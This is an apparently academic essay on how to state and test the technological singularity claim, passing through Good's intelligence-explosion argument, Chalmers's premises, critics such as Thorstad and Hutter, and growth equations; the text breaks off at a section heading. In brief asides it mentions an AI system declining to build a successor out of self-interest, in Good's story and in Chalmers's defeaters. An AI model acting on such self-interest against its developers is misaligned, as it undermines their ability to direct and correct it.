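# Stating and Testing the Technological Singularity: Verbal Arguments, Mathematical Models and Growth Data

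## What the singularity claim says and what a test of it needs

The technological singularity is a hypothetical time at which technological progress becomes so fast that human affairs cannot go on as before. Most people who expect one think machines will cause it by becoming able to design better machines, which then design better ones still, until human engineers no longer take part. The idea began among mathematicians in the 1950s and 1960s, spread through science fiction, and has since attracted economists, philosophers and the heads of AI companies.

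The singularity claim, as a claim about history, is that technological progress will become fast enough to end human affairs as we know them. Mathematicians used the word first, for a point at which a function goes to infinity or has no defined value. Much of the confusion about the subject comes from carrying that meaning over to the historical claim, which does not require anything to become infinite.

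### Four statements of the claim

The word "singularity" entered the subject through a memoir of the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in February 1957. His friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote it for the American Mathematical Society. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about ever-accelerating technology and changes in the way people live, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people know them could not continue. Ulam gave the subject only that sentence. He did not date the conversation or make clear which of the two men chose the word, and he mentioned no thinking machines. The sentence before it concerns von Neumann's fear that people might stop valuing abstract science, so the worry may have been as much cultural as technical. Little can be inferred from the exact phrasing either, because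 Ulam (1957) told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in a letter that the first draft was written in haste.

Seven years later, Good (1965), a British statistician, proposed a cause in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought the step from human level to ultraintelligence would be short, because if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability at all, double the money would probably buy an ultraintelligent one. He gave no equation or rate, but he thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within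 the twentieth century. Nobody did, which counts against his timing but not against his claim that such a machine, if built, would lead to an intelligence explosion.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, combined Good's proposed cause with Ulam's term, "singularity". In *The Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that technology would soon create greater-than-human intelligence, whether in computers, networks, people closely coupled to computers or biologically improved brains. That intelligence would speed up progress, including the creation of still greater intelligence in still less time. Vinge called the result a singularity because it is a point where "our old models must be discarded". He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended. He considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and noted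 that von Neumann seemed to have had only normal progress in mind.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who made the idea famous, defined the Singularity as a future period in which technological change is so fast and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life (*The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*). Unlike Good, who starts from a machine, Kurzweil starts from a long trend. In what he calls the law of accelerating returns, each stage of evolution, first biological and then technological, uses the methods of the stage before it, so the whole process keeps speeding up, and superhuman machines are one of its later products. He found the same idea in von Neumann's remark, which he took to mean that progress is exponential, although Ulam had written only that it was accelerating, which does not have to mean exponential growth. In a set of questions and answers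 about the book, also titled *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil dated the Singularity to 2045 and predicted that the nonbiological intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing.

### Infinity, horizon and loop

These writers use "singularity" for at least three things. In the mathematical sense, it means a quantity going to infinity. Kurzweil illustrates this with y = 1/x, which is 10 at x = 0.1, 1,000 at x = 0.001, and undefined at x = 0. But in *Epilogue*, Kurzweil (2005) denied that computation, memory or any other measurable thing would become infinite, and put the capacity of the universe at about 10⁹⁰ calculations per second.

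"Singularity" can also mean a horizon past which prediction fails, by analogy with the event horizon of a black hole, the surface that hides the interior from anyone outside. Vinge's claim that our old models must be discarded fits this meaning, as does Kurzweil's later position. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) explained to a critic that he had always meant the metaphor this way, and that seeing past the horizon is difficult but not impossible.

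Good's explosion is instead a runaway feedback loop, in which machines design more capable machines. Forethought's recent *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* divides the loop according to what AI improves: software, chip technology or the production of chips. The software loop has the shortest generation time (the time it takes to go round the loop once), because a new model needs only training, while more chip production needs new factories.

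The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted singularity talk into three schools (accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion) and observed that their modest versions support one another while their strong versions conflict. For example, someone who extends Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to predict the computers of 2099 contradicts the other two schools. The forecast describes a period that the event horizon school considers unpredictable, and it leaves out the intelligence explosion, in which machines smarter than people should push progress off the old curve. Kurzweil combines conflicting claims in one sentence of his epilogue, where he asks how present-day brains could imagine the civilization of 2099 and also credits that civilization with 10⁶⁰ calculations per second.

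Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, collected nine meanings from the literature.

| Meaning | What happens |
|---|---|
| A. Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and society changes with it |
| B. Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of better technology |
| C. Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop |
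| D. Emergence of superintelligence | Minds smarter than human ones come into existence |
| E. Prediction horizon | Present knowledge no longer allows forecasts |
| F. Phase transition | New forms of organization replace the old, as when posthumans succeed humans |
| G. Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection pays more and more until instability brings a crisis |
| H. Inflexion point | Growth passes its fastest moment and begins to slow |
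| I. Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some field becomes infinite in finite time |

Sandberg remarks that few people, if any, find the last one plausible, yet critics have assumed that everyone means this one and dismissed the whole subject as unphysical.

A few of the nine are linked. Infinite progress in finite time would entail accelerating change, and a quantity that has passed its inflexion point for good is not on its way to infinity. But infinity, horizon and loop are logically independent, since any of them can occur without the other two. A savings account that pays compound interest is a feedback loop, but its balance never becomes infinite and the holder can calculate it decades ahead. As an example of a horizon on its own, Sandberg cites a market model in which price and quantity adjust to each other in turns. For some supply and demand curves the sequence becomes chaotic,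 and a tiny error in the starting figures grows until the forecast is useless, even though nothing in the market has become larger or more intelligent. A quantity that follows the formula C/(T − t) goes to infinity at time T, but its path can be calculated in advance and the formula implies no particular cause.

Superintelligence does not require acceleration either. In what Sandberg calls a linear takeover, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year until it overtakes ours. People notice differences near their own level far more readily than differences well below it, so the overtaking feels like an explosion although the pace never changed. AI forecasters also separate the speed of progress from self-improvement. According to *What are the differences between a singularity …*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Yudkowsky has come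 to think that ordinary improvement by human researchers might produce a sudden leap before any self-improvement starts, while the AI researcher Paul Christiano considers an intelligence explosion very likely but predicts a slow takeoff.

### Four shapes of growth

"Accelerating" growth can follow many different curves. Linear growth does not accelerate, because it adds the same amount every year. Exponential growth increases by the same percentage every year, so its doubling time never changes. Logistic growth looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling. Sandberg's example is knowledge in a universe with a finite stock of useful facts, where each discovery leaves fewer to make. Hyperbolic growth follows C/(T − t), or a power of it, and reaches infinity at the date T.

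Every quantity in the table starts at 1. The linear one gains 1 per decade, the exponential one doubles every decade, the logistic one at first grows almost as fast as the exponential but has a ceiling of 20, and the hyperbolic one equals 60/(60 − t).

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Logistic | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
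| 30 | 4 | 8 | 5.9 | 2 |
| 40 | 5 | 16 | 9.1 | 3 |
| 50 | 6 | 32 | 12.5 | 6 |
| 59 | 6.9 | 59.7 | 15.2 | 60 |
| 60 | 7 | 64 | 15.4 | no value |

For forty years the hyperbolic quantity is the slowest of the four. It takes 30 years to double, then 15, then 7.5, and because each doubling takes half as long as the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 60 years. About five weeks before the 60 years are up, it reaches 600. The last entry in that column need not be taken literally. Sandberg compares this kind of blow-up to the singularities in theories of gravity, which mark where a theory stops applying. In the same way, a growth model that blows up at a certain date suggests that some factor outside the model will take over near that date, though the model may still describe the years before it well.

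Some curves grow faster than any exponential but stay finite at every date. Kurzweil claims that information technology follows such a curve, with the rate of exponential growth itself growing exponentially. "Super-exponential" describes both these curves and those that reach infinity at a finite date, so the word alone does not show whether the formula breaks down at a finite date.

A logarithmic scale makes the shapes easier to tell apart. Equal distances on it represent equal multiplications rather than equal additions, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. A semi-log chart uses a logarithmic scale for the quantity and an ordinary one for time. On this chart the exponential column becomes a straight line, because it doubles every decade. The linear column bends downward (its factors are 2, 1.5, 1.33, 1.25 and 1.2), the logistic column flattens toward its ceiling, and the hyperbolic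 column bends upward. Hyperbolic growth becomes a straight line only on a log-log chart, which has logarithmic scales on both axes, with time counted backwards from T.

A semi-log chart also removes the "knee" at which Kurzweil's exponential curves seem to take off, because it shows exponential growth as a straight line. On an ordinary chart, the position of the knee depends on the vertical scale, and the technology writer Kevin Kelly objected that the apparent leap to infinity will therefore always be "just about now". Kurzweil replied that an exponential does look the same everywhere, but its consequences differ. A network that grows from 10,000 computers to 80,000 interests a few thousand scientists, while one that grows from 10 million to 80 million changes the world. He is right about that, but the growth curve alone can't show when those consequences will arrive. In his own parable,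 lily pads double until they smother a lake, and the last seven doublings take them from under one percent of the surface to all of it. Predicting when that will happen requires knowing the size of the lake, which the growth curve doesn't show. Anyone who argues from exponential growth to a singularity likewise has to specify the threshold that growth must reach to produce one.

### What makes the claim testable

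In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to criticize Vinge's idea in writing, and 13 did. He explained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998) that conversations about the singularity ranged so widely that they rarely stayed on one point long enough to examine it. A testable claim keeps a discussion on one point in four ways.

A testable version of the singularity claim specifies a quantity that people can measure without first agreeing about the conclusion, such as world output per year rather than "progress". It predicts a pattern in that quantity, such as doubling times that shrink instead of staying fixed. It gives a date or a condition ("once AI systems do most AI research"), because otherwise any failure can be explained by saying the singularity has not happened yet. It also needs a rival prediction for comparison, because an observation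 supports a claim only to the extent that the observation would be less likely if the claim were false.

Ulam's sentence meets none of these requirements. Good gave a date and defined his machine by what it can do, which made the prediction specific enough to show that the date was wrong. Vinge went further by describing what he would expect if no Singularity were coming. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work needed for further gains. This is a real rival, but neither description fits if human engineers keep improving hardware. Vinge's signs of an approaching Singularity, the automation of increasingly high-level jobs and the ever faster spread of ideas, are even weaker tests because rapid ordinary progress would also produce them.

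Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 gives a date and appears to give a quantity, but measuring that quantity requires converting intelligence into calculations per second. His figures imply about 10²⁶ for all human brains together, and the target is a billion times that, or 10³⁵. The forecast could come true without the singularity claim coming true, if the world's computers reached 10³⁵ in 2045 while human affairs went on much as before. Kurzweil also compares exponential growth with a weak alternative, the "intuitive linear view", which usually fits worse. A logistic curve is harder to rule out. In year 20 of the table it stands at 3.5 and the exponential at 4, a difference that nobody could detect that early with noisy data.

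Different meanings of "singularity" also need different kinds of evidence. Sandberg thinks that data on past growth probably cannot count for or against an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon, because fitting a curve to past data assumes the process has already begun. In *Models of a Singularity*, Sandberg (2011) suggested looking instead at feedback loops with increasing returns, where doubling the inputs more than doubles the output, and at progress toward minds that people can copy cheaply, whether AI systems or emulated brains.

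There are four positions on what the singularity claim needs. Some hold that a verbal causal argument like Good's is enough, because critics can dispute its premises one at a time. Others hold that the claim needs a mathematical model, because "better machines design better machines" fits a process that fizzles out as well as one that explodes. Kurzweil, whose book contains more than forty graphs of exponential progress, treats the growth curves themselves as the evidence. Finally, some critics hold that no observation could count for or against the claim. In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, for example, the historian Michael Bess calls visions like Kurzweil's "neither verifiable nor falsifiable".

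## The case for stating the claim in words

Many sound predictions need no equation. A farmer who knows that burning straw ignites the straw beside it can predict that a dry field will burn, without calculating the speed of the fire or charting earlier fires. The verbal case for an intelligence explosion likewise identifies a cause and gives reasons to think it will operate, without specifying how fast. The argument does not depend on growth charts, so it would hold even if all of them were misleading.

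### Good's argument, step by step

Good concluded directly that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines than people can. He had sketched the same argument in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), where the explosion begins once people assign a good enough machine to design a better one.

Two steps are missing between the better design and the explosion. First, the machine has to be able to improve on itself, not only on human work. The philosopher David Chalmers explains why it can in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). People built the machine, so if it can design something better than anything people can design, it can design something better than itself. Second, the process has to repeat. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) points out that Good took this for granted. The process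 repeats if every more intelligent machine is also a better designer, because each machine can then design something better than anything its own designer could, and therefore better than itself.

In 1962 B. V. Bowden remarked on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that Bowden had overlooked the intelligence explosion. A machine of human ability might not repay its cost, but it would bring an ultraintelligent one within reach. Good also considered a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He answered that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that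 it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

### From AI to AI+ to AI++

Chalmers wanted an argument that forces opponents to choose which premise to deny. He used three levels of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. (The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard an earlier talk and complained, in an article on the site of IEET, a futurist think tank, that Chalmers would not define these terms. The published paper does define them.) The argument has three premises:

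- **Equivalence:** people will create AI before long.
- **Extension:** if there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
- **Amplification:** if there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the conclusion is that AI++ will exist within a few centuries. Chalmers chose generous periods to make the premises hard to deny.

Chalmers defends the equivalence premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to simulate closely enough to reproduce its behavior. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out a weakness in the evolutionary argument. Evolution may have needed extraordinary luck to produce intelligence, and we would not notice, because observers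 exist only on planets where it succeeded. Chalmers later gave that argument a secondary role and relied mainly on simulation. Some critics say a simulated brain would have no real mind. He replies that the argument depends only on intelligent behavior.

The extension premise depends on how people first build AI. Chalmers argues that they will probably use an "extendible" method, one that engineers can easily improve. Computer programs and learning algorithms are extendible. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because doing it better does not produce geniuses. Brain simulation has a similar limit, since a more faithful copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original, but simulation might still help researchers find an extendible method.

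The amplification premise rests on Good's own reasoning. Chalmers calls the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creator AI₀, and uses δ for the gap in intelligence between them. A later machine counts as the next in the sequence only if it is more intelligent than its creator by at least δ. If every machine in the sequence produces such a successor, intelligence rises by at least δ each time and must eventually reach the level of AI++.

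The argument then depends on whether each machine can produce such a successor. Chalmers supports this with the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If one designer is 10% more intelligent than another, the best machine it can design is at least 10% more intelligent than the best machine the other can design. Chalmers calls this the most crucial assumption in the argument. It only has to hold for one type of system over a limited number of generations, such as 100, provided that this many steps add up to superintelligence.

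Each premise also includes the qualifier "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy. Others are motivational, as when people ban the research or an AI+ system decides that a successor would not be in its interest. Chalmers considers motivational defeaters the most likely kind. He deliberately does not define a defeater as anything that would prevent a singularity, because the claim would then be that there will be a singularity unless something prevents it, and the same could be said of almost anything.

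The clause still weakens the conclusion. As the philosopher Jesse Prinz observed, the likelihood of AI++ depends on the likelihood of defeaters, so the argument alone cannot show that superintelligence is probable. The clause also makes some failures hard to interpret. If AI systems stopped improving because the world ran out of chips, the shortage could count as a defeater, which would leave the argument intact, or it could mean that the systems never had the capacity to build better successors, which would make the proportionality thesis false. Chalmers concedes that resource limits could be classified either way.

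### An explosion without a measure of intelligence

The argument so far assumes that intelligence is a single quantity. Many psychologists accept this for humans, but others deny it, and a scale that works for humans may not work for machines. Chalmers therefore restates the argument without the word "intelligence".

Chalmers avoids having to define general intelligence by basing his argument on a self-amplifying capacity, G, such as programming ability. Suppose that human programmers have ability 100 and the best program they can write has programming ability 110. If the ability to write programmers rises in proportion to programming ability, that program can write one with ability 121, which can write one with ability 133. After n generations, ability is at least 100 × 1.1ⁿ.

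An explosion in programming ability might not matter much to anyone except programmers. So Chalmers adds H, a capacity that people care about, such as the ability to reason about science, and assumes that a large enough increase in G always produces some increase in H. If G grows without limit, H does too. Even a capacity that has little to do with design could increase indirectly. For example, better designers need not be happier, but they may be better at creating happy systems.

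With the restatement, the vagueness of "intelligence" is no longer a reason to reject the singularity. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that people's human point of view will distort any measure they devise. Chalmers made the good point in reply that such a measure would at least capture something humans care about, so an explosion in it would still be important.

But the link between G and H is weak. Suppose that scientific ability rises by one point each time programming ability grows tenfold. This satisfies Chalmers's condition, since a large enough rise in G can produce any level of H, but a thousandfold improvement in programming adds only three points of scientific ability. The rule for G is already a growth equation, Gₙ₊₁ ≥ δGₙ, with generations in place of years (δ is now a ratio, 1.1 in the example). Chalmers therefore still has to measure G, although he avoids measuring general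 intelligence.

### Arguing without trends

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, then at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that studied the risks of superhuman AI, went further than Chalmers in listing assumptions their argument did not need. In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), they did not assume that Moore's law would continue, that hardware progress determines software progress, or that faster computers necessarily think faster. Nor did they assume that technological trends are exponential rather than S-shaped, or even that AI progress will speed up. They also set aside the question of whether machines can be conscious.

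Muehlhauser and Salamon argued that an intelligence explosion is a convergent outcome, one that many different paths lead to. Eyes, which evolved many times in separate lineages, and markets, which have emerged in many societies, are other examples. They also argued that people tend to underestimate the likelihood of anything that can happen in many ways. This approach has an advantage over extrapolation. A prediction based on transistor counts loses its support when the trend ends, but a prediction that could come true by any of five routes can still hold if one is ruled out.

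Stating the claim in words does not eliminate the numbers. Muehlhauser and Salamon defend the claim that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, which contains both a probability and a date. Convergence cannot supply the date, since something with many possible causes may still take a thousand years. In *Singularity Objections*, McCabe (2008) wrote that the case for AI does not depend on Kurzweil's graphs, but he still forecast from a hardware trend. He cited growing processing power and better brain scanning, and expected machines comparable to the brain to become cheap within a few decades.

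Chalmers distrusts extrapolation from hardware because he thinks the main obstacle to AI is finding the right algorithms. He still relies on the record of computing to support the extension premise, arguing that AI+ should follow AI quickly because new computer products always soon become obsolete. To justify "soon after" in the amplification premise, he assumes that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than the brain. Neither assumption is unreasonable, but both concern rates, which a critic can check only with measurements.

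### Two histories that fit the same sentence

The most serious difficulty for the verbal argument is that it doesn't specify the size of the gains. "Each machine builds a better one" is true whether every machine is 10% more capable than its builder or the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. Both sequences in the table start at 1.

| Generation | Gain of 10% every time | Gain halves every time |
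|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.100 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.155 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.184 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.206 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.213 |
| 50 | 117 | 1.214 |
| 100 | 13,781 | 1.214 |

With steady gains, the hundredth machine is almost 14,000 times as capable as the starting point. With halving gains, capability levels off at about 1.21 times the starting point, even though every machine improves on its builder.

Shrinking gains do not always lead to a ceiling. Capability grows without limit if and only if the sum of the percentage gains does. Gains that start at 10% and halve each generation add up to only 20%, so capability has a ceiling. If the gains are instead 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on (10% divided by the number of the generation), both their sum and capability grow without limit. But capability takes about 620 generations to double and about six billion to grow tenfold. An argument that proved only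 that improvement has no limit would therefore be compatible with growth too slow to be called an explosion.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott raised the problem of shrinking gains against Chalmers. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers (2012) answered that his definitions already exclude them, because a successor counts only if it beats its creator by at least δ. With δ set at 10%, the halving sequence contains an AI₁ but no AI₂. The reply is correct and protects the logic of the argument, but it moves the problem into the premise that every machine will produce a successor that counts. The proportionality thesis has to support that premise. Chalmers admitted that he had no knockdown argument for AI++ and that the success of his case might depend largely on that thesis.

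Even "10% more intelligent" depends on the choice of scale. If each generation of machines scores 10% higher than the last on one scale, another scale can rank them in the same order but give the first generation 10 points and each later generation one point more than the one before. On that scale, the gains are 10%, 9.1%, 8.3% and falling. Chalmers acknowledges that for any measure on which his argument works, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it fails. He reasonably asks for a measure that fits our intuitions about intelligence, but those intuitions are not very precise about how much more intelligent one machine is than another.

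A teacher who heard Chalmers speak at Berkeley offered a parody of the verbal argument. A superteacher is someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher at every teaching activity. Teaching teachers is one of these activities, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Teachers have trained teachers for millennia, and no such explosion has occurred. Chalmers suggests that the parody fails because we may not be able to produce a superteacher, because a teacher who is 10% better need not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and because the human brain sets a limit. These are good reasons, but they are facts about teaching. Good's argument has the same verbal form as the parody, so that form cannot be what makes it sound.

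Chalmers's method partly succeeded in the debate that followed his paper. He counted about seven of the 26 published commentaries as wholeheartedly skeptical, and only three of those engaged his arguments in detail. McDermott at least had to say which step he rejected, as Chalmers had wanted. But none of the commentators concentrated on the proportionality thesis, which Chalmers had identified as crucial. Perhaps a verbal argument makes it too easy to pass over the premise that most needs to be quantified.

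### Whether the gains would hold up

The philosopher David Thorstad took up that premise twelve years later in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come near the human level, but attacks the assumption that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeded ours by orders of magnitude. He considers this claim extraordinary, meaning improbable before anyone looks at the evidence, so he thinks its defenders must give "many excellent reasons" for it.

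Part of that burden falls on a stronger claim than the one Chalmers makes. Thorstad says that exponential growth is often too slow for an intelligence explosion, and gives the example of intelligence that doubles every two years, which takes twenty years to grow a thousandfold. That seems fast enough to end human affairs as we know them. Chalmers's sequence needs only enough steps of a fixed size, with no acceleration. Still, Thorstad is right that a long run of proportionate gains needs positive support, and Chalmers gives very little.

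The main example Chalmers gives is Alan Turing. Chalmers argues that a relatively small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person led to a huge difference in what they designed, "a computer and nothing of importance". Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. The example also confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and designed no computers. Chalmers could reply that his argument works just as well with design ability in place of intelligence. Thorstad anticipates this reply and rightly answers that Turing's machines had no obvious ability to design anything, so they are no evidence that design ability amplifies itself. Ord lists better, more recent examples of AI systems that have found a more efficient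 way to multiply matrices and helped write the code for new AI systems. These show that machines can contribute to the loop, but not that the gains are proportionate.

Thorstad also expects good ideas to become harder to find, as fish do in a pond after the easy ones are caught. In the 1950s the drug industry produced more than forty approved drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. He argues that putting machines in charge of the research would not help, because the problems themselves have become harder.

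The best reply to the objection that ideas get harder to find is that more research labor may make up for it. Chip research became about eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, yet the doublings of Moore's law continued because companies spent far more on research. Thorstad takes this as a warning, since human society cannot raise its spending like that forever. In an intelligence explosion, however, the research produces more research labor. The economic models that Ord reviews include both effects, and in some cases the extra labor outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Which effect is larger depends on the returns to research in AI, and no verbal argument can settle that.

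Bottlenecks also limit the size of the speedup. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays as slow as before, the whole process runs only ten times faster. Thorstad thinks that mining, building factories and generating power are likely to be the slow part of AI development. A tenfold speedup would still fit a decade of progress into a year, but it would be a single jump rather than an explosion. Chalmers agrees that there are also physical limits, but replies that it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop close to the highest possible intelligence. His reply suggests that there is room for intelligence above ours, but it doesn't show that machines could reach it quickly.

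Thorstad's remaining objection is that performance rises more slowly than the resources behind it. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modeling of oil reservoirs, where exponential growth in computing power produced only linear improvement. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. This is good evidence against using hardware growth to measure intelligence. It is weaker evidence that ability grows slowly, because the growth rate depends on the scale used to measure ability. Chess and Go players use Elo ratings, on which a lead of 400 points means expected odds of about ten to one at any level. A rating that rises linearly therefore means exponentially better odds against any fixed opponent, so a defender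 of the singularity hypothesis could call the same improvement exponential.

Chalmers has a fallback argument in case gains in intelligence do diminish. Machines could become faster and more numerous without becoming cleverer, and he imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises an objection to arguments from speed by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, that a dog would never beat a decent human at chess, however fast it thought. This objection doesn't apply to Chalmers's being, which starts with the abilities of a genius. A better objection is that the fallback argument depends on a specific and enormous increase in speed, so it needs figures even more than the original argument did.

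### What it is that explodes

The AI researcher Marcus Hutter agrees with most of Chalmers's conclusions but thinks Chalmers "cleverly circumvents" the question of what intelligence is. Hutter (2012) argues in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that without a definition, it is unclear what an explosion would look like or whether anyone would notice it.

He imagines a society of software minds and considers two kinds of growth. In an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter becomes ever more efficient computers. Humans outside would soon be too slow to follow events directly. For a while they could record events and replay them slowly, but eventually they could measure only crude physical properties such as heat. The society might look like noise, because a perfectly compressed message is indistinguishable from a random one. In an outward explosion, computers of fixed efficiency take over more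 and more matter, and humans lose the competition for resources. Humans would certainly notice the loss, though they might not recognize the expansion as a growth in intelligence.

The inhabitants might not notice anything either, because if every process in their world ran a thousand times faster, their clocks and conversations would speed up together. Hutter asks whether an intelligence explosion has happened if nobody inside or outside experiences one.

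Chalmers replied that the acceleration would probably not be uniform, so the inhabitants could compare themselves with processes that had not sped up. Better algorithms would also let them do new kinds of things, not just do the old ones faster. Even an inward explosion would probably have effects visible from outside. Chalmers separated faster hardware from better algorithms and let people stipulate which counts as greater intelligence.

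The historical claim allows a stronger reply, because historians could establish that human affairs as we know them had ended without agreeing on a definition of intelligence, just as they can establish that an empire fell without agreeing on why. An outward explosion would satisfy the singularity claim whatever people called its cause. Hutter's demand has more force against the intelligence explosion. A fully inward explosion could in principle leave the rest of the world unchanged, in which case the only evidence for it would be measurements of the machines. So anyone who predicts one has to choose the capacity that will grow, as Chalmers did with G, and say how to measure it.

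### Speed, size and date

Vinge's attempt to state his idea in as few words as possible shows what a verbal claim can leave out. In a 1998 mailing-list discussion (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), he reduced it to two statements: superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of continued technical progress, and its existence would bring kinds of progress that are harder to understand than those of the past. He added that this did not specify what the world afterwards would be like, and that the transition could be sudden (a "hard takeoff") or gradual (a "soft takeoff").

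Hanson had organized the debate believing that Vinge had a specific analysis to defend, and he was disappointed. He concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon superhuman intelligence would arrive and how fast change would follow, but they were no longer part of the concept. Another participant had suggested that AI would evolve quickly because it could directly pass on what it learned. Hanson replied that this might make AI evolve faster, all else being equal, but that the question was how fast.

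Vinge's two statements are easier to defend than a forecast because they commit him to less. Good and Chalmers go further by describing a mechanism and arguing that if machines can design better machines, the gains do not shrink too quickly, and nothing intervenes, then machine ability will go far beyond ours. This argument is useful even without an equation because it shows that AI need not stop improving at human level, and it gives researchers a reason to check whether better AI systems are proportionately better at improving AI.

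The conditional does not contain the numbers needed to calculate speed, size or date. With gains of 10% per generation, a hundredfold improvement takes 49 generations. That takes about four years if each generation lasts a month and almost five centuries if each lasts a decade. With gains of 1%, the same improvement takes 463 generations. The proportionality thesis is compatible with all these schedules.

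## The case for stating the claim in equations

Good's argument covers both machines that level off at 1.21 times their starting ability and machines that improve almost 14,000-fold, because it doesn't specify how much each improvement adds to the next. Anyone who writes an equation has to specify this, and the outcome then follows by calculation. Sandberg values models mainly because they make assumptions explicit. He thinks their predictions may matter less than seeing how the outcome changes when an assumption changes. For example, one way to formalize Vinge's essay, which contains no equation, is to assume that technology improves exponentially and that each new technology shortens the doubling time. Progress might then become infinite at a finite date or merely keep accelerating, depending on the exact form of the equation.

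### The growth exponent

Many recent models of an intelligence explosion start from the equation

dA/dt = kAʳ

In the equation dA/dt = kAʳ, A is the ability of the AI systems, or any other quantity that contributes to its own growth. The derivative dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, and the constant k scales that speed. The growth exponent r measures the strength of the feedback. Doubling A multiplies the speed by 2ʳ, so the speed stays the same if r = 0, doubles if r = 1, and quadruples if r = 2.

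When r = 1, the speed is proportional to A, so every doubling takes as long as the last and growth is exponential. When r is below 1, the speed lags behind A and every doubling takes longer than the one before. A still grows without limit, but more slowly than any exponential. When r is above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period.

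The case r = 2 takes only a few lines to solve. Dividing both sides of dA/dt = kA² by A² and multiplying by dt gives dA/A² = k dt. Integrating both sides gives −1/A = kt + c, where c is a constant. If A starts at A₀ when t = 0, then c = −1/A₀, and rearranging gives

A = A₀/(1 − kA₀t)

The denominator shrinks steadily from 1 and reaches zero at t = 1/(kA₀), where A becomes infinite. If A₀ = 1 and k = 1/60, the formula becomes 60/(60 − t), the hyperbolic curve that ends in year 60. Since kA₀ is the growth rate at the start, the time left is always 1 divided by the current growth rate. On such a curve, a quantity growing at 2% a year would become infinite in 50 years, and one growing at 50% a year in two years.

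Every other exponent above 1 also gives a finite date. In the table, A starts at 1 and k is 1/60, so every row begins with growth of about 1.7% a year.

| r | First doubling | Time for each later doubling, compared with the one before | A becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 years | 2 times as long | never |
| 0.5 | 49.7 years | 1.41 times as long | never |
| 1 | 41.6 years | the same | never |
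| 1.1 | 40.2 years | 0.93 times as long | year 600 |
| 1.5 | 35.1 years | 0.71 times as long | year 120 |
| 2 | 30 years | half as long | year 60 |
| 3 | 22.5 years | a quarter as long | year 30 |

The rows for r = 1 and r = 1.1 differ by less than a year and a half over the first doubling. Someone with ordinary noisy data would take them for the same process, although only one ever reaches infinity.

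### Where the exponent comes from

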